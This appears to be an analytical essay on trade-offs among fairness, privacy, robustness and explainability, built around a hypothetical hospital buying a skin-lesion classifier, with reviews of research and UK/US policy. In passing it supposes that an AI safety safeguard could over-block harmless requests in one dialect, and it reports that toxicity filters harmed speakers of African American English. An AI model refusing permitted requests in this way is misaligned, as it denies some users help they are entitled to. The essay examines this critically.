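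Improving one quality can also damage another. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) collects examples for every pair among five qualities: fairness, privacy, robustness, explanations and estimates of uncertainty. Either quality in a pair can affect the other, so there are 20 combinations to consider. For instance, some fairness methods move the model's decision boundary closer to the training cases, so a smaller change to an input can cause an error.

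Another example is a classifier that gives a doctor a set of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee that, say, 90% of such sets contain the right one. The guarantee can hold on average but fail for one group of patients. To bring that group up to 90%, the classifier has to produce larger sets for them, and people decide more accurately when the sets are small. Equalising the guarantee can therefore widen the gap between groups in how often doctors reach the right diagnosis.

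Cresswell set out to find harmful effects, so the collection does not show how common they are. It also overstates at least one of them. Cresswell writes that all six defences tested by Song and colleagues made membership inference more successful, but three of the defences had no such effect on one of the image datasets.

Cresswell invents a bank, SiloBank, to show how separate teams can fail. Its compliance team tests a new credit-card model and finds no bias, and its validation team approves the model's robustness. The privacy team then asks for better protection, so the developers retrain the model with differential privacy, but nobody repeats the fairness test. Months later, customers discover that the bank is rejecting financially secure women, because the retraining has made the model less fair.

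The SiloBank case is a stronger argument for testing all the qualities together than for giving them a single pass mark. The compliance team had approved a version that the bank never used. Repeating the test on the final version would have revealed the problem without merging the teams or their requirements. Cresswell does recommend mixed teams, but also recommends automated tests after every change and priorities that developers, users and affected people agree on before development starts.

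### Why each quality needs its own limit

Combined scores let an improvement in one quality make up for a loss in another. Suppose the supplier retrains the classifier to cope better with new cameras, and B scores both versions out of 100:

| Quality and how B scores it | Current version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: 100 minus the drop in detection with a new camera | 88 | 99 |
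| Fairness: 100 minus the gap in detection between groups | 98 | 90 |
| Privacy: 100 minus the membership attacker's advantage, in percent | 94 | 94 |
| Average | 93.3 | 94.3 |

The average rises by a point even though the gap between the groups has grown from 2 points to 10. If fairness counted double, the current version would score higher, at 94.5 against 93.3. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and B cannot determine what they should be by measuring the classifier.

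A list avoids this problem because the classifier has to pass every item. But more tests mean more chances to fail by bad luck. If a good classifier has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of four independent tests, it will fail at least one 19% of the time. B can reduce this risk with larger samples, which is better than letting a good result on one test cancel out a bad result on another.

Separate limits are also necessary because different people are entitled to set them. B's dermatologists can judge how many extra missed cancers they could catch, but they are not entitled to decide how much privacy A's patients should give up, since those patients bear the risk and gain nothing when the classifier works better with B's cameras. Discrimination law limits what either hospital can accept, whatever its doctors prefer.

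The word "trustworthy" tends to hide these decisions. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined roughly 100 sets of guidelines. They linked trustworthiness to transparency, reliability, fairness, privacy, human oversight and even economic growth, but no single link appeared in every set. Reinhardt concludes that the term is becoming a label for everything people consider good, which makes it impossible to put into practice.

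Reinhardt also found that guidelines rarely discuss conflicts between their principles, such as transparency and privacy. The EU guidelines are a partial exception, as they include instructions for developers to identify and document trade-offs. The documents are from 2022 or earlier, but the criticism applies to any contract that requires trustworthiness without specifying how to test it.

ISO/IEC's draft standard 24029-3 classes comparisons between groups as performance analysis and separates them from robustness tests because the two have different purposes, even when they use the same kind of measurement. The same photographs can therefore serve both. But a supplier following the robustness standard may treat the group comparison as somebody else's job and leave it out, so B should require it under its own heading.

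Even robustness can be too broad for a single limit. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that accidents and attacks call for different estimates. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may occur every time if an attacker knows how to trigger it.

They also describe how a broad term can lead to omissions. Researchers may call for "AI safety" rules and assume these include protection against attackers, while officials who are used to separating safety from security leave it out. Qi and colleagues therefore want risk management to cover both safety and security explicitly, whatever definitions people prefer. They cite nuclear energy, where safety and security developed under separate treaties and policies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested closer cooperation.

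### Are they all forms of stability?

There is a more ambitious argument for treating these qualities together. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that each one requires a system to stay stable under a particular set of changes, and that conflicts arise because the sets differ:

| Aim | What changes | What should stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The hospital, the camera or other surroundings | The system's performance |
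| Fairness | The group a person belongs to | Outputs, or error rates |
| Privacy | One person's record in the training data | The behaviour of the trained model |
| Explainability | Details that should not matter | The output, which should still respond predictably to details that do matter |

This closely matches the definition of robustness as a target that stays within a tolerance when a modifier changes. Differential privacy even has the same mathematical form. Its inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets comes first, so for any result that has a non-zero probability,

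|ln Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − ln Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]| ≤ ε.

For differential privacy, the target is the logarithm of the result's probability, the modifier is one person's record, and the tolerance is ε. For group fairness, the target might be the share of melanomas found, the modifier the skin-tone group, and the tolerance the largest acceptable gap.

However, the classifier that always answers "benign" is perfectly robust, fair and private in this sense, so B still needs a minimum level of performance.

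Testing group fairness also differs from a controlled robustness test. B can photograph the same lesion with two cameras, but to compare skin tones it has to use different patients, who may also differ in age or in how early they see a doctor. A gap between the groups is real whatever its cause, but B cannot conclude from this comparison alone that skin tone caused it.

Other requirements do not fit the pattern at all. Doctors' reliance on the classifier should vary with whether its output is right. Many data protection duties, such as having a legal ground for using a photograph or deleting a skin-tone label on time, concern what the hospital does rather than how stable the model is.

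### What the simulation can show

Binkyte and colleagues propose resolving conflicts between requirements with a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. An accurate model uses every pattern that helps it predict, including some that are unfair or hold only at one hospital. A rule against all patterns linked to age, for example, would also remove legitimate medical information. A developer can use the graph to block only the unwanted influences.

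They tested this on 6,000 simulated patients, predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days. Age affected laboratory results, which were a legitimate reason for a different prediction. It also affected patients' insurance type, which they treated as an unfair stand-in for age. Hospitals differed in their policies, which affected readmission, and in image artefacts, which had no effect on it.

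The researchers compared five methods:

- ordinary training on age, laboratory results, insurance and artefacts
- the same training with random noise added to every input for privacy
- training without age as an input, with a penalty for differences between age groups
- training on data from several simulated hospitals, with the insurance type varied artificially
- training on only the laboratory results and the hospital's identity, chosen with the causal graph

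The model based on the causal graph did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Training on data from several hospitals gave the most robust results at a hospital left out of training. Adding noise reduced accuracy, yet an attacker could still infer the type of insurance, partly from the laboratory results.

These results are weak evidence about how often the aims conflict in practice. The study measured fairness by how much a prediction depended on insurance, and privacy by how well an attacker could guess a patient's insurance, so any method that stopped using insurance would tend to improve both. It measured explainability as the share of the variation in predictions that came from approved inputs, so a model with only approved inputs automatically got the highest possible score.

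The model based on the graph was also the only one that received the hospital's identity directly. That may be why it was the most accurate, even though it ignored insurance, which affected readmission in the simulation. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge these points and describe the simulation as a proof of concept. They add that membership inference, the main privacy concern for the lesion classifier, could produce a different ranking.

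Another reason for caution is that the fairness score depends on which models are compared, so it can rank models but cannot serve as a pass mark. To calculate it, the researchers divide a model's dependence on insurance by the highest dependence among the models compared, then subtract the result from 1. Suppose three models change their predictions by 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06 on average when the insurance type changes. The third model scores 0.80, but the same model would score 0.50 if the researchers dropped the first one from the comparison.

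The paper also compares the methods without weights, rejecting a method only if another beats it on both qualities being compared. One version of the lesion classifier in the score table is more robust and the other is fairer, so this approach would reject neither, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

It is still useful to look for a shared cause before accepting a trade-off. Changing the exposure setting, for example, improves both robustness and fairness. But it doesn't protect the privacy of A's patients, because their records had already influenced the classifier before B bought a camera.

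### The dispute over what institutions should cover

Governments face a similar choice when they decide what a public body should test. The UK's AI Safety Institute began in 2023 with a broad remit. According to The Independent, then prime minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and will concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute,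 a research organisation, and others.

The government did assign work on bias elsewhere. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the ministry was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. Using specialised bodies can be sensible, because finding a weapons risk takes different skills from finding discrimination in hiring.

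This division of work succeeds only if both sides can test the same systems. Kyle describes the challenge as support for developing solutions to bias, whereas the institute was to take a leading role in testing models. For example, a safeguard against misuse might block harmless requests more often in one dialect than in another. The security testers might not look for this, and the people working on bias might not have access to the model.

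In the United States, the dispute concerns NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its online edition notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. That instruction does not mention fairness or harmful bias, so it does not by itself require NIST to drop "fair" from the framework's list of characteristics.

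In December 2026, NIST published the draft successor as SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", a label NIST (2026) had already used in November for a draft report on attacks. Until a final version is published, a contract that refers to "the NIST characteristics" should name the edition or, better, state the requirements in full. Otherwise a new edition could change what the supplier has to show.

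NIST also has a separate privacy framework. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* that an update to this framework covers privacy risks from AI and automated decisions. So an organisation can keep privacy on a general list of qualities and still give it specialised guidance.

### Should fairness and privacy count as AI safety?

Researchers also disagree about the scope of AI safety, a field that includes much of the work on robustness. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that the field cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy. They reject two narrower views, one that limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of engineering.

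First, they argue that the narrower views separate problems with the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. Second, they expect a broad field to prevent more harm because it would choose projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. They therefore think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

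One objection is that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would still get priority if it prevented the most harm, but not automatically. Their reply depends on the field being able to estimate and compare such different harms. In practice, a merged team might favour whatever is easiest to measure, or whatever its managers consider urgent.

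Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal is also about organising research, not setting the standards a system must meet. People who work together on the same data can still apply different limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recognise that questions of justice, power and legitimacy are not always about reducing harm. If part of fairness is a matter of justice, that part needs separate attention even under the broadest definition of safety.

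Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the word "safety" can conceal harm. For example, an AI system might reject a job applicant for reasons linked to race or gender, even when it works as its developers intended and no attacker is involved. Without an explanation, the applicant has no evidence for a complaint, and the company could still call the system safe. An independent tester could detect the pattern by comparing matched applications, but only if someone requires that test.

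### What research on safety leaves out

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) offers data on this separation. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers, defined mainly as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, rose from 34 (0.5% of papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they outnumbered the 1,213 papers on ethics, a category that included fairness and privacy.

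| Over the whole period | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. Some race-focused papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models better behaved, harmed speakers of African American English. Researchers presented this work as ethics research, although it concerned the side effects of safety measures.

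Part of this pattern follows from the study's definitions, which place social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. Silva acknowledges this and offers three further measures that are meant to be independent of the labels. One, how often safety papers discuss race, clearly depends on them. The other two, where papers on race appear and what vocabulary they use, are better evidence.

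The figures are also weak evidence about the robustness research relevant to the lesion classifier. The study puts the robustness of specialised image models in a third class, reliability, and did not check the papers in that class for race. A paper on how a skin-cancer classifier performs with different cameras and skin tones could therefore be missing from the count. The model read only titles and abstracts, so it also missed anything that authors discussed only in the main text.

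The data also do not show that separation caused the neglect. Ethics papers grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, somewhat faster than the conferences as a whole, so safety research did not simply displace them. However, there is good evidence that people who read only the safety papers at these conferences would have learned very little about racial harm. A hospital that relied only on a supplier's safety report could have the same problem.

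### Four questions for the lesion classifier

For any two requirements, B can ask whether they have the same target, concern the same changes, need the same remedy and have the same decision-maker. If all four answers are yes, one requirement is enough. If only some are yes, B should keep separate limits but share whatever the requirements have in common, such as test photographs.

| Requirements compared | Same target? | Same changes? | Same remedy? | Same decision-maker? | What B should do |
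|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma detection with new cameras, for all patients and for those with darker skin | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, B | Write one requirement with a limit for each group |
| Robustness to new cameras, and the gap between groups | No, a rate and a difference between rates | No, the camera and the group | Sometimes | Partly, since discrimination law also applies | Set separate limits and use the same photographs |
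| Resistance to altered photographs, and to membership inference | No, correct labels and secrecy about patients | No, the photograph and the training record | No, and the remedies may conflict | No, B for the first, A and the law for the second | Set separate limits and repeat both tests after retraining |
| Robustness to new cameras, and doctors' reliance | No, the classifier's results and the doctors' decisions | Partly, since a new camera can affect both | No, camera settings or retraining, and instructions for doctors | Yes, B | Set separate limits and use the same list of tested cameras |

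The first row's answer, "usually", is close enough to yes, because B would deal with the same supplier and the same cameras whichever group the failure affected. The joint requirement could read: "With each of B's cameras, the classifier must find at least 87% of melanomas in each skin-tone group and lose no more than three points compared with A's camera." The version that finds 74% of melanomas in darker skin would fail both parts.

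This requirement still does not limit the gap. A classifier that found 99% of melanomas in lighter skin and 87% in darker skin could pass with a gap of 12 points. If B considers that unacceptable, it needs the separate limit in the second row.

The third row matters most when the supplier wants to retrain. Suppose A limits a membership attack's accuracy to 55% when half the candidates are in the training data. If adversarial training raises that accuracy from 53% to 65%, as in the earlier example, the new version fails, and B cannot waive A's limit in exchange for better robustness.

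B may be able to change its own requirement instead. If the software accepts photographs only from the clinic's cameras, over a secure connection, an outsider has far fewer opportunities to submit an altered one. B could then accept less resistance to such attacks and keep the version that better protects A's patients. B would have to reconsider if it later let patients upload photographs from home.
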